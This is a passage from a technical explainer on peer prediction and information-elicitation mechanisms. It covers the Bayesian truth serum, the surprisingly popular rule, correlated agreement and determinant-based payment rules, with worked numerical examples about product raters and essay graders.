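Raters may also know things that the scorer doesn't. Waggoner and Chen note that two people who both consider a restaurant worth four stars can expect different ratings from others, because one of them is picky or especially fond of Chinese food. Miller and colleagues describe a reviewer who recognises the names on a panel and concludes that 70% of its members are economists. If the scorer's forecast ignores this, she may misreport to move it closer to her own. Miller and colleagues propose letting raters report such beliefs too, preferably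 before they see the product, because seeing it may unconsciously change what they remember believing.

### What no payment rule can do

A better formula can't remove all of these requirements. Suppose a scorer wants to know whether a product broke on a Monday or a Tuesday, and the day is unrelated to anyone else's experience. The Monday owner and the Tuesday owner then have the same beliefs about what their peers will report, so, as with the dog breeder and her two breeds, both can expect the same payment for any given report. If "Monday" is the one report that pays the Monday owner most, it also pays the Tuesday owner most, and the Tuesday owner does better by lying.

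Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, prove in general that if two signals lead an agent to the same beliefs about her peers' signals, no rule can make honesty strictly better than lying, even if the scorer knows the prior. They also show that when signals lead to different beliefs, a scorer who knows the prior can elicit them by scoring a forecast of all the peers' reports together. For example, an agent may know only whether two peers saw the same thing. She may learn nothing from this about either peer alone, but it changes her forecast for the pair.

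A scorer who doesn't know the prior faces a further obstacle. Compare two markets in which products produce good and bad experiences at the usual rates:

| | Market 1 | Market 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of High products | 50% | 87.4% |
| Rater's experience | good | bad |
| Her probability that the product is High | 0.654 | 0.654 |
| Her probability that an honest peer reports "high" | 0.712 | 0.712 |

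The two raters had opposite experiences but hold the same beliefs about their peers. If the scorer uses the same payments in both markets, each report has the same expected payment for both raters. A rule that makes "high" strictly better for the satisfied rater in Market 1 therefore does the same for the dissatisfied rater in Market 2. To keep both honest, the scorer has to know which market each rater is in.

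Jurca and Faltings construct such pairs of priors for any number of possible answers. They conclude that no payment rule can make honesty a strict equilibrium for every prior if agents report only their answers and the payments can't depend on the prior. A flat fee for every report makes honesty an equilibrium, but not a strict one, because agents are paid the same whether they lie or not.

Asking more questions doesn't always help either. Waggoner and Chen's result for the breeder and the novice holds no matter how many questions the scorer asks, so a scorer who doesn't know what information the agents have still has to make assumptions about it.

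Jurca and Faltings also consider giving up honest individual reports but still aiming for an accurate total. The scorer publishes a running tally of the answers. Agents avoid any answer whose published share is well above what they expect, and report honestly once the tally is close to their expectations. Suppose they expect 40% of people to favour A, 40% to favour B and 20% to favour C, but the tally starts at one third each. An agent who favours C will at first falsely report A or B, which brings the tally closer to what she expects. Later honest reports let the agents revise their expectations, and the tally converges to the true distribution of opinions. Jurca and Faltings show that suitable payments can make this behaviour an equilibrium even if the scorer doesn't know the prior.

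### Asking for predictions

The raters already have the forecasts that the scorer lacks. A scorer could ask each rater how likely her peer is to report "high" and reward her answer with a proper scoring rule. But the scorer can't infer her experience from an answer of 0.536 without knowing what she would have predicted without that experience.

Witkowski and Parkes solve this problem by asking each rater twice how likely a peer is to have a good experience. Before trying the product, the rater in our example says 0.65. Afterwards she says 0.712 if her experience was good and 0.536 if it was bad, so the direction of the change reveals her experience. The scorer infers a peer's experience from the peer's predictions in the same way, then checks both of the rater's predictions against it. Raters can have completely different priors, provided that each thinks a good experience makes another good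 one more likely.

The method works only for two signals, and the scorer has to reach people before they have an opinion. A travel site can ask customers when they book and again after their stay, but a pollster usually can't do the same because most respondents already have an opinion when the poll begins.

### The Bayesian truth serum

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a method that needs only one round of questions. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. The scorer doesn't need to know the prior.

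Let x_k be the share of respondents who give answer k. Let m_k be the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that share, which is found by averaging the logarithms of the predictions and converting the result back. A respondent who answers k and predicts the shares p_j receives the sum of two scores:

Information score = ln(x_k / m_k)

Prediction score = Σ x_j ln(p_j / x_j), summed over all answers j.

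The prediction score is a logarithmic score for her forecast of the others' answers. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so she does best to state what she expects. The information score depends on her own answer and is positive if that answer is more common than people predicted.

Suppose a very large number of honest raters try the product. Those with a good experience predict that 28.8% of reports will be "low", and those with a bad experience predict 46.4%. The scores for each answer depend on the product's quality:

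| | High product | Low product |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share of "low" | 15% | 55% |
| Mean prediction for "low" | 31.0% | 37.5% |
| Information score for "low" | −0.725 | +0.384 |
| Actual share of "high" | 85% | 45% |
| Mean prediction for "high" | 68.2% | 60.9% |
| Information score for "high" | +0.220 | −0.302 |

A rater with a bad experience believes the product is Low with probability 0.786. Her expected information score is

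"low": 0.214 × (−0.725) + 0.786 × 0.384 ≈ +0.15
"high": 0.214 × 0.220 + 0.786 × (−0.302) ≈ −0.19.

She therefore reports "low", even though she thinks "high" will probably be the more common answer. For a rater with a good experience, the expected scores are +0.04 for "high" and −0.34 for "low".

Rewarding surprisingly common answers works because each rater has evidence that some of the others lack. A rater with a bad experience expects 46.4% of reports to be "low". She knows that others with a bad experience predict the same share, but that those with a good experience predict only 28.8%. So she expects people, on average, to underestimate how common her answer is. For the same reason, a rater with a good experience expects people to underestimate how common "high" is.

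A short calculation turns this intuition into a proof. Let y be the true class and r the answer of some other respondent. In a large population of honest respondents, the share who answer k is Pr(k | y), and someone who answered r predicted it to be Pr(k | r). If the answers are conditionally independent, Bayes' rule gives

Pr(k | y) / Pr(k | r) = Pr(y | k, r) / Pr(y | r).

The information score for answer k is the logarithm of the left side, averaged over all the other respondents. On the right side, only Pr(y | k, r) depends on k, so choosing an answer amounts to choosing a forecast of the true class. This forecast is based on the respondent's own answer and someone else's, and is scored with the logarithmic rule. Since that rule is proper, a respondent expects the highest score when she reports her real signal. The scorer never has to make this forecast or learn the true class.

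In the rating example, honesty is worth about 0.34 to a rater who had a bad experience, compared with 0.07 under the original method. It is worth more because the answers of a large population reveal the product's type, while a single peer's report gives little information about it.

The proof assumes a large population, so that the observed shares match the true probabilities and no single answer affects those shares. It also assumes a common prior, which means that two people with the same signal must have the same beliefs. Without a common prior, a rater with a bad experience might think the public is too gloomy. She expects 46.4% of reports to be "low" but believes that everyone else has predicted 70%. If she is right, "low" will score ln(0.464 / 0.70) ≈ −0.41 and "high" will score ln(0.536 / 0.30) ≈ +0.58. She therefore expects to score higher by lying, because she thinks her honest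 answer, "low", will be less common than people predicted.

The scorer also learns less than under the original method. As Waggoner and Chen note, the truth serum reveals how many people gave each answer but not how the answers relate to the true class. That may be enough for an opinion survey, but a scorer who wants to know whether a product is High or Low also needs a way to interpret the answers. Like the original method, the truth serum has equilibria in which people are not honest.

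### Small groups

With only a few respondents, the truth serum can reward lying. Suppose there are three raters. To score one against another, the scorer leaves out both and calculates the share of each answer from the one remaining report. This would give shares of 0 and 1, and the logarithm of 0 is not finite. Prelec's formula for small groups therefore adds one imaginary vote for each answer, so the share of "low" is always one third or two thirds.

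This makes "low" look surprisingly common. In each comparison, a rater with a good experience expects an information score of −0.18 if she honestly reports "high" and +0.21 if she reports "low". Witkowski and Parkes (2014) find the same failure in another example in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*. The number of respondents needed to avoid it depends on the prior, which the scorer doesn't know. They also note that the penalty has no limit if someone predicts that an answer will receive no votes or all of them.

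Their alternative works for any group of at least three if there are only two signals and the raters share a prior. Each rater again gives an answer and a prediction. To score Ann's answer, the scorer starts with the probability that Bob gave to "high", raises it if Ann answered "high", and lowers it by the same amount if she answered "low". The amount is the distance from Bob's prediction to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The scorer treats the adjusted number as a forecast of Carol's answer and scores it with the quadratic rule. Ann's own prediction earns a separate score under the same rule.

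Under the quadratic rule, the expected loss from a forecast is the square of its distance from the forecaster's real belief, so Ann wants the adjusted number to be as close as possible to what she would believe if she knew Bob's experience as well as her own. Suppose both had a bad experience. Bob predicts "high" with probability 0.536, and the adjustment produces either 1 or 0.071. If Ann knew that both experiences were bad, she would give "high" a probability of 0.478, which is closer to 0.071 than to 1.

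In general, a good experience would put Ann's belief above Bob's prediction and a bad one would put it below. The two adjusted numbers are equally far from Bob's prediction, so the one on the same side as her belief is always closer to her belief. If Ann had a bad experience, she expects a payment of 0.663 for answering "low" and 0.536 for "high". If she had a good one, she expects 0.712 for "high" and 0.643 for "low". Her total payment for her answer and prediction is always between 0 and 2.

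For more than two signals, Zhang and Chen let another agent make the forecast. Every agent first reports a signal. The scorer then shows Ann's report to Bob, who predicts the reports of the remaining agents. Ann and Bob both earn more when his prediction is more accurate. A false report from Ann would mislead Bob and lower her own expected payment. This also works for any group of at least three, but Ann's signal has to be useful to Bob even though he already has his own.

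### Surprisingly popular answers

Comparing actual and predicted answers can also help a scorer decide which answer is correct. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that receives more votes than people predicted.

One example of the rule uses the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, probably because they know it is a large, historic city in the state. Those who say no probably know the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect to be in the minority. Both groups therefore predict many yes votes. The actual number is lower than predicted, which makes "no", the correct answer, surprisingly popular.

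The rule can also recover information that majority voting loses when inspectors often overlook a fault. In the earlier example, inspectors report a fault in 40% of faulty items and 10% of sound ones, so the majority always says there is no fault. Suppose half of all items are faulty. An inspector who sees a fault predicts that 34% of the others will report one, and an inspector who sees none predicts 22%. These predictions average 26.8% for a faulty item and 23.2% for a sound one. The actual share of inspectors reporting a fault is higher than predicted for the faulty item and lower than predicted for the sound one, so the surprisingly popular answer is correct both times.

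Asking people how confident they are can't replace these predictions. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions with opposite correct answers but the same votes and confidence levels. No method that uses only votes and confidence can get both right, even if every respondent reasons perfectly. The predictions differ between the two questions because they also reflect what respondents think would happen if the other answer were true.

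Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions judged by dermatologists and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The improvement was 48% for state capitals but 14% for general knowledge, where respondents mostly predicted nearly even splits and the rule had few chances to overturn the majority. For artworks, the rule corrected a bias towards low prices. An average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority vote of the professionals got this right only 10% of the time. The rule needed only about a quarter of the votes to place a work in the higher category.

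These results depend on honest answers and predictions, but the rule does nothing to encourage them. A respondent who wants a particular answer to win can vote for it and predict that hardly anyone else will. For a sound item in the inspection example, about 12% of the panel could produce a false verdict of "fault" by voting for it and predicting that nobody else would. Under majority voting, the group would need more than 44% of the panel. Prelec and colleagues recommend using the truth serum to discourage this. Its prediction score heavily penalises an extreme false prediction, but the penalty deters only people who care more about the payment than about which answer wins.

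## How do answers to many tasks remove the reward for following the crowd?

Raters usually judge more than one product, so the scorer can use their answers about other products to estimate how often people say "high" in general. The scorer can then pay only for agreement beyond what this tendency would produce, without knowing the prior or asking anyone for predictions.

In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) turned this idea into a payment rule for questions with two possible answers. A rater earns 1 if her report on a shared product matches her peer's, and loses 1 if her report on a second product matches his report on a third. The scorer checks each of her reports once for the reward and once for the penalty.

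An honest peer reports "low" for 35% of all products. A rater who has just had a bad experience expects him to report "low" for this product with probability 0.464. Her expected payments are therefore

"low": 0.464 − 0.35 ≈ +0.114
"high": 0.536 − 0.65 ≈ −0.114.

"High" is still the report most likely to match, but it would match even more often on an unrelated product. After a good experience, she expects +0.062 from "high" and −0.062 from "low".

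A rater who always gives the same answer gains nothing, because her reports match her peer's equally often on the same product and on different ones:

| | Match on the same product | Match on different products | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.625 | 0.545 | 0.08 |
| Rater always says "high", peer honest | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Both always say "high" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rule also helps the expert from the earlier inspection example, whose peers report a fault in 40% of faulty items and 10% of sound ones. If half of all items are faulty, her peers report a fault 25% of the time. When she sees a fault, reporting it earns her 0.40 − 0.25 = +0.15 and denying it earns her 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15. Under the agreement payment, she earned more by denying it.

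Answers about other products also help distinguish the two markets in the previous section, where a satisfied rater in the first market and a dissatisfied rater in the second both expected their peer to report "high" with probability 0.712. Peers report "high" for 65% of products in the first market and 80% in the second, so the expected reward for reporting "high" is now +0.062 for the satisfied rater and −0.088 for the dissatisfied one.

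Dasgupta and Ghosh were mainly concerned with effort. A worker who labels every image "clean" without looking at it earns 0 on average, so the scorer can make looking worthwhile by raising the payments. The honest average in the rating example is

2 × Pr(High) × Pr(Low) × (0.85 − 0.45)² = 0.08.

If trying a product takes a rater 1 unit of effort, the scorer must multiply the payments by more than 12.5. The highest and lowest payments are then about 25 units apart, compared with 37 under the forecast rule of Miller and colleagues. When 90% of products are High, an honest rater's average payment before scaling drops to 0.029, and the required multiplier rises to about 35. It grows without limit as one class approaches certainty.

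### Correlated Agreement

With more than two classes, different answers can also be evidence that both agents looked. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extend the rule to such cases. Their starting point is a matrix called Δ (delta), which compares how often two signals occur together on one task with how often they would occur together on unrelated tasks:

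Δ(i, j) = Pr(rater observes i and peer observes j) − Pr(rater observes i) × Pr(peer observes j).

For the rating example this gives:

| | Peer has a good experience | Peer has a bad experience |
|---|---|---|
| Rater has a good experience | 0.4625 − 0.4225 = +0.04 | 0.1875 − 0.2275 = −0.04 |
| Rater has a bad experience | 0.1875 − 0.2275 = −0.04 | 0.1625 − 0.1225 = +0.04 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays honest raters the sum of the diagonal, 0.08. This works well if matching signals have positive entries and all other pairs have negative ones. Shnayder and colleagues give apes and monkeys as a case where it doesn't. Suppose half of all photographs show leopards, which everyone recognises, and the rest show apes or monkeys in equal numbers. Labellers mistake an ape for a monkey, or a monkey for an ape, 20% of the time. The matrix is then:

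| | Ape | Monkey | Leopard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ape | +0.1075 | +0.0175 | −0.125 |
| Monkey | +0.0175 | +0.1075 | −0.125 |
| Leopard | −0.125 | −0.125 | +0.25 |

Honest labellers earn 0.465 on average under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. If both agree to label every ape "monkey" too, they add the two entries of 0.0175 and earn 0.50.

The Correlated Agreement rule removes this advantage by treating "ape" and "monkey" as a match. Its score S(i, j) is 1 if Δ(i, j) is positive and 0 otherwise. An agent receives the score for her and her peer's reports on a shared task, minus the score for her report on a second task paired with her peer's report on a third. Honest labellers now earn 0.50 too.

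The proof that no pair of strategies does better takes only a few lines. Let F(i) be the rater's report when she observes i, and G(j) the peer's report when he observes j. The expected payment is

Σ Δ(i, j) × S(F(i), G(j)), summed over all i and j.

Each score is 0 or 1, so the sum can't exceed the total of the positive entries in Δ, and honest reporting reaches that total. If the rater always gives the same report, the score no longer depends on i. Each column of Δ adds up to zero, so her expected payment is then zero whatever her peer does.

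Shnayder and colleagues call this guarantee informed truthfulness. No pair of strategies earns more than honesty by both agents, and any pair in which at least one agent ignores her signals earns strictly less. Some false reports can still earn as much as honest ones. For example, a labeller who sees an ape expects the same payment for "ape" and "monkey", since both match the same reports. Shnayder and colleagues consider this acceptable because she has to look at the photograph to earn anything and gains nothing by lying afterwards. The guarantee is less useful to a scorer who needs to tell apes from monkeys. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), honesty is strictly better if no two rows and no two columns of the matrix have the same pattern of signs.

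Such ties are common in practice. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments of 104 questions from large online courses. About a third of the questions with three possible grades met the condition that Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule requires, and none with more than three did, mostly because students who disagree tend to choose neighbouring grades. Correlated Agreement had no tied grades for roughly half of the questions. These figures are based on the grades students reported, which may differ from what they thought.

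The scorer needs to know only the signs in Δ, and can estimate them from the reports. To keep agents from influencing their own scores, Shnayder and colleagues split the tasks in two and use the signs from each half to score the other. Agents also have little to gain by distorting the estimates, because honest reports scored with the correct signs give the highest possible expected payment. With estimated signs, the guarantee is only approximate, and the number of tasks it requires grows with the cube of the number of classes.

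### The determinant rule

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a rule that doesn't need the signs at all. For two raters and two classes, it works as follows:

1. Both raters report on the same products, and the scorer divides these into two batches of at least two.
2. For each batch, the scorer counts how often both said "high" (a), only the rater did (b), only the peer did (c), and neither did (d).
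3. The scorer calculates the determinant of each batch, ad − bc. It is positive if the raters tend to agree and negative if they tend to disagree.
4. The rater's payment is the product of the two determinants.

The same formula applied to the probabilities in the rating example gives 0.4625 × 0.1625 − 0.1875² = 0.04, the same number as in Δ. The expected determinant of a batch is this number times a constant that depends on the batch's size. The constant is 2 for a batch of two products, so honest raters who report on four products expect a payment of (2 × 0.04)² = 0.0064.

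Now suppose that the rater switches half of her "low" reports to "high". The probabilities become 0.55625 for both "high", 0.26875 for only the rater, 0.09375 for only the peer and 0.08125 for neither, and the determinant falls to 0.02. In general, let x be her probability of reporting "high" after a good experience and z after a bad one. Her strategy multiplies the determinant by x − z:

| Rater's strategy, with an honest peer | x − z | Determinant | Expected payment for four products |
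|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0.04 | 0.0064 |
| Switches half of the "low" reports | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0016 |
| Always says "high" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swaps all "high" and "low" reports | −1 | −0.04 | 0.0064 |

Garbling her report, so that it depends on her experience only partly or not at all, brings x − z closer to zero. With more classes, her strategy is a larger matrix of probabilities, and its determinant lies strictly between −1 and 1 unless she only relabels the classes.

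The peer's strategy multiplies the determinant by a factor of its own, x′ − z′. For four products the expected payment is therefore

4 × (x − z)² × (x′ − z′)² × 0.04².

Honest reporting makes (x − z)² equal to 1, and the rater can't do better than that whatever the peer does, so honesty is a dominant strategy. If the peer ignores his experience, the rater's expected payment is zero whatever she reports. Kong therefore requires honesty to be strictly better than garbling only when the rater expects an informative peer to be honest. The raters can also hold different priors.

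The second batch makes honesty a dominant strategy. With a single determinant, as with Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, an honest rater loses money when her peer swaps the labels and would do better to swap them too. With two batches, the peer's swap makes both determinants negative, so their product stays positive. For the same reason, a rater's pay doesn't change if she swaps all her own labels. A rater who thinks one star is the best rating and five stars the worst earns as much as one who reads the scale correctly, so the scorer has to find out by other means what her labels stand for.

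The payments also measure the quality of the reports. If the raters' errors are conditionally independent, the determinant in the rating example is

Pr(High) × Pr(Low) × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.04,

where each 0.4 is how much more often one rater has a good experience with a High product than with a Low one. For an expert who always recognises the true class, one of these factors is 1. The determinant rises to 0.10 and her expected payment to 0.04, more than six times that of an ordinary rater. Kong proves that when at least three agents give informative reports, differences in expected payment are proportional to differences in quality, as measured against the ground truth that the scorer never sees.

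### Why two classes need four tasks

If a batch contains only one product, one of the four counts is 1 and the others are 0, so the determinant is always zero. Kong's rule therefore needs at least two products in each batch. Aznag and colleagues prove that no other rule can offer the same guarantees with fewer than four products in total.

With k products, the probability of any set of reports is a product of k entries from the table of joint probabilities, so the expected payment is a polynomial of degree at most k in those entries. It has to be zero whenever the reports are unrelated, which for two classes means whenever the determinant is zero. It also can't be negative anywhere, because a rater could then earn more by always giving the same answer. But the determinant changes sign as it passes through zero, so the polynomial can stay nonnegative only if it has the determinant squared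 as a factor. That factor has degree four, so k must be at least four.

Aznag and colleagues show that with four or five products, the expected payment must be Kong's squared determinant times a constant. Other rules become possible with six. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule works with three because it assumes that the raters' experiences are positively related, while these results are about rules that work however the experiences are related.

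*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extends the result to n classes, which need 2n tasks, so a five-star scale needs ten. If one rater uses five stars and the other only thumbs up or down, every rule of this kind gives the five-star rater an expected payment of zero.

Having enough tasks doesn't solve every problem when there are three or more classes. Suppose each of three signals is equally likely and leads a rater to the following beliefs about her peer's signal:

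| Rater's signal | Peer observes 1 | Peer observes 2 | Peer observes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The signals are related, but the third row is the average of the other two, so the determinant is zero and honest raters would earn nothing on average. Kong proves that when there are more than two classes, any rule that uses a fixed number of tasks and gives both raters these guarantees misses some relations of this sort.

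### When tasks differ or raters plan ahead

All these rules assume that agents can't distinguish tasks before they see their signals. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) lists this among the standard assumptions.

Suppose instead that half of all products come from a famous brand and half from an unknown brand, and that 90% of the famous brand's products are High, compared with 10% of the unknown brand's. Half of all products are still High and 65% of experiences are still good, but raters can see the brand. A rater who has a bad experience with the famous brand expects her peer to report "low" with probability only 0.266. Since peers report "low" for 35% of all products, an honest "low" now earns her −0.084 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, and a false "high" earns +0.084.

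She can do better still without trying any of the products. If she reports "high" for every product of the famous brand and "low" for every other product while her peers are honest, she earns 0.16 on average, compared with 0.08 if she is honest too. Under the determinant rule, the same strategy earns four times as much as honesty. The scorer can prevent this by comparing products only within a brand, but would have to do the same for every other feature that raters can see beforehand.

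The proofs also assume that a rater uses the same strategy on every task. Shnayder and colleagues show that this assumption is harmless under their rule and Dasgupta and Ghosh's if each rater receives the tasks in random order. A rater who varies her strategy from task to task then earns the same on average as if she had used a mixture of those strategies throughout.

Their argument doesn't cover the determinant rule, which multiplies results from different tasks. A student who receives four essays at once might, for example, decide not to fail all of them. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, proves that honesty is still a best response to such a choice if the peers treat all tasks alike. The argument is easy to follow for two batches of two products:

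- If the rater gives the same report on both products in a batch, the determinant is zero.
- If her two experiences in a batch were the same, she has no reason to expect her peer to prefer one product to the other. Positive and negative determinants are equally likely, and the average is again zero.
- If her experiences differed, honest reports give an expected determinant of 0.712 − 0.536 ≈ 0.176, and reversed reports give −0.176.

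Her best choice is therefore to be honest in both batches or to reverse her reports in both.

Honesty is no longer dominant if the peer also plans his answers ahead. Suppose he always answers "high", "low", "high", "low". An honest rater then earns zero on average, but one who copies the pattern earns 1 every time. If both raters use the pattern, each earns 1 without trying anything they rate, whereas if both are honest, each earns 0.0064 in the rating example. Kong's rule gives each rater the tasks in a separate random order, which makes such a pattern difficult to coordinate.

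### How much the payments vary

Two honest raters who report on four products under Kong's rule receive a payment of 0 in about 95% of cases, 1 in 2.8% and −1 in 2.1%. To compensate them for one unit of effort per product, the scorer would have to multiply these payments by 625, so honest raters would owe 625 units in 2.1% of cases.

Part of this variation comes from the arbitrary division into batches. Aznag and colleagues remove it by averaging over all possible divisions. With payments scaled so that the expected payment can't exceed 1, their rule for four products is:

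| Reports on the four products | Kong's rule | Average over all divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Both "high" twice and both "low" twice | 4 or 0 | 8/3 |
| Rater alone "high" twice and peer alone "high" twice | 4 or 0 | 8/3 |
| Each of the four combinations once | −4 or 0 | −4/3 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

The expected payment stays the same. Aznag and colleagues prove that no other formula with the same number of tasks and expected payment has a lower variance. In the rating example, the variance falls by about 48%, from 0.78 to 0.41. But the standard deviation is still about 25 times the honest average of 0.026, so four products give very little evidence of whether a particular rater was honest.

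The raters can also skip the fourth product if the first three all produce the same combination of reports, because the payment is then zero whatever they report on the fourth. Aznag and colleagues use the saving to include a fifth product a quarter of the time, which lowers the variance further while keeping the average number of products at four or below.

They also describe a rule without a fixed number of tasks. The scorer notes the rater's first report and continues until she repeats it. She earns 1 if her peer's reports on those two products match and loses 1 if his reports on the first two products match. With two classes this takes three products on average, and it can detect relations that the determinant misses. A rater can manipulate a faster version for larger scales. In some cases it pays more the longer she takes to repeat her first report, so she gains by avoiding that report.

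Variation in the score matters even more when the reward isn't proportional to it. Zhang and colleagues point out that employers often pay a bonus above some threshold and that students care about their letter grade. They use a two-question case to show that Correlated Agreement can fail under such rewards. In the rating example, suppose a rater has good experiences with both products and the scorer uses each product as the comparison for the other. If she honestly reports "high" twice, an equal penalty cancels every reward, so her score is always zero. If she falsely reports "low" for the second product, her average score is still zero, but her actual score is positive with probability 0.712 × 0.288 ≈ 0.21. A bonus for positive scores would therefore reward her for lying.

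Paying in lottery tickets, as Miller and colleagues suggested, solves this problem but adds more randomness. Zhang and colleagues reduce the added randomness by dividing the tasks into groups and holding a separate lottery for each. For tasks where the only possible reports are "high" and "low", they also propose enforced agreement, in which the scorer decides in advance how many "high" reports each rater may have. If a rater submits more, the scorer changes randomly chosen ones to "low", and if she submits fewer, the scorer changes some to "high". The scorer then pays for agreement. Saying "high" too often no longer helps, because the scorer removes the extra "high" reports at random and may change a correct one. Some of the rules they tested keep honesty the best strategy for any reward that rises with the score. Among these, enforced agreement usually responded most strongly to effort,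 relative to its random variation.

### When observations are finer than the reports

Comparing tasks changes the outcome for the essay graders from earlier. When they were paid for agreeing, the teacher's line between "low" and "high" rose from 0.1 until everyone reported "low".

Frongillo and colleagues show that under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, a line can last only if a grader whose impression falls exactly on it thinks her peer is as likely to be below it on this essay as on any other. With the line at 0.1, she puts that probability at 0.516 for this essay, compared with 0.528 for essays in general. Reporting "high" therefore pays her slightly more, as it does for graders just below the line. As they switch to "high", the line moves down to 0 and stays there.

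This is a clear improvement, because the reports remain informative. But the teacher can't choose what "high" means, since only a line at 0 is stable, and that line splits the essays evenly between the two grades. Suppose she wants to reserve "high" for the top quarter of impressions, those above 0.95. If everyone else follows her instructions, a grader gains by reporting "high" for any impression above 0.26, which means misreporting the roughly 18% of impressions that lie between 0.26 and 0.95.

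The determinant rule has the same stable line in this model, and so does Witkowski and Parkes's method for small groups. When Frongillo and colleagues made the distribution of quality lopsided, the line moved towards the longer tail, but the teacher still could not control it.

They suggest asking for more detail than the teacher needs. Graders report "low", "medium" or "high", the teacher pays them by Correlated Agreement, and she then decides whether "medium" counts as high or low. She can adjust the payments to obtain several stable lines in the same model and choose the one closest to the standard she has in mind.

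## What stops everyone from giving the same false answer?

A rule that makes honesty an equilibrium usually has other equilibria too, and some of them may pay better. Under the agreement payment in the rating example, honest raters match 62.5% of the time, while raters who all say "high" about every product always match.

The forecast rule of Miller and colleagues has the same weakness, even though honesty is a strict equilibrium under it. Honest raters earn an average of

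0.65 × (−0.601) + 0.35 × (−0.691) ≈ −0.632.

If everyone says "high", each rater earns −0.340. A rater who alone switched to "low" would earn −0.624, whatever her experience was, so nobody has a reason to switch. Everyone saying "low" is also an equilibrium, but it earns raters less than honesty does. Each rater earns −0.767, and one who alone switched to "high" would earn −1.243.

Waggoner and Chen prove that every rule with a finite number of possible reports has an uninformative equilibrium, in which nobody's report depends on what they observed. If all her peers ignore their experiences, a rater's own experience doesn't help her predict their reports, so she has no reason to base her report on it. The raters are then playing an ordinary game in which each picks a report, and Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, though the players may have to choose at random.

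Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, list all the equilibria of the forecast rule for two possible reports. There are always between seven and nine, and the paper's formulas give seven for the rating example. Two of the seven pay more than honesty. In one, everyone says "high". In the other, raters with good experiences are honest, 19.5% of those with bad experiences say "high", and raters earn an average of −0.595.

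That second equilibrium is also a tipping point. As long as fewer than 19.5% of raters with bad experiences say "high", the others do better to be honest, but above that share they gain by saying "high" too. Among raters with good experiences, only 12% need to say "low" before the rest gain by doing the same.

### Three ways to agree without being honest

Constant answers are only one way for raters to coordinate. They could also swap the labels, reporting good experiences as "low" and bad ones as "high". Or they could report something irrelevant that everyone can see without effort, such as the length of an essay. Suppose half of all products come in a red box and half in a blue one, regardless of quality. Raters could then say "high" for red and "low" for blue without trying the products.

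The average payments in the rating example are as follows, with an asterisk for patterns that are not equilibria:

| | All honest | All say "high" | All swap labels | All report the colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement payment | 0.625* | 1 | 0.625* | 1 |
| Forecast rule | −0.632 | −0.340 | −0.760* | −0.554 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Determinant rule, four products | 0.0064 | 0 | 0.0064 | 0.25 |

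The two rules that compare several products remove the reward for constant answers, but they pay raters far more for reporting the colour of the box than for reporting honestly. Kong's proof that honesty is a dominant strategy under the determinant rule assumes that a rater sees only her own signal, so it doesn't cover raters who also see the colour. An honest rater whose peer reports the colour earns nothing on average.

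### Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium

Kong and colleagues keep the forecast rule but change its payments in two steps. First, they choose a scoring rule under which raters earn more from honest reporting than in any other equilibrium where reports depend on experiences. In the rating example, their formula pays 1 when both reports are "low", 0.593 when both are "high" and nothing otherwise. Honest raters then earn 0.437 on average, compared with 0.426 in the best other equilibrium of this kind.

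Raters still earn more if they all always give the same answer, since each earns 1 when everyone says "low". The second step is therefore to fine a rater whenever all the other raters give the same report. Her own report doesn't affect the fine, so her incentives and the equilibria stay the same. But if all the raters always give the same answer, each pays the fine every time.

Honest raters sometimes pay the fine for unanimous answers too, because a good product may please everyone. The group must be large enough to make this rare, and in the rating example the paper's condition requires at least 22 raters. With 22, the fine is about 0.60, which reduces the payment for always saying "low" to 0.40. Honest raters pay the fine only 1.6% of the time and still earn 0.427.

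Like the original rule, this solution works only if the scorer knows the prior. It also fails if good and bad experiences are equally common, because the scorer then cannot tell honest reports from swapped ones.

A scorer who doesn't know the prior can never rule out swapped labels, as Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove. Imagine a mirror image of our market, in which 65% of experiences are bad and 35% are good. Honest raters there submit the same reports as raters here who swap the labels, so any rule that doesn't depend on the prior must pay both groups the same. If honesty always paid strictly more than swapping, then

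honesty here > swapping here = honesty in the mirror market > swapping in the mirror market = honesty here,

which is impossible. A scorer who knows only that most experiences are good could tell the two apart. Kong and Schoenebeck also consider swapping unnatural and risky, since it takes a great deal of coordination. Even if it succeeds, raters still have to try the product and earn no more than they would by being honest.

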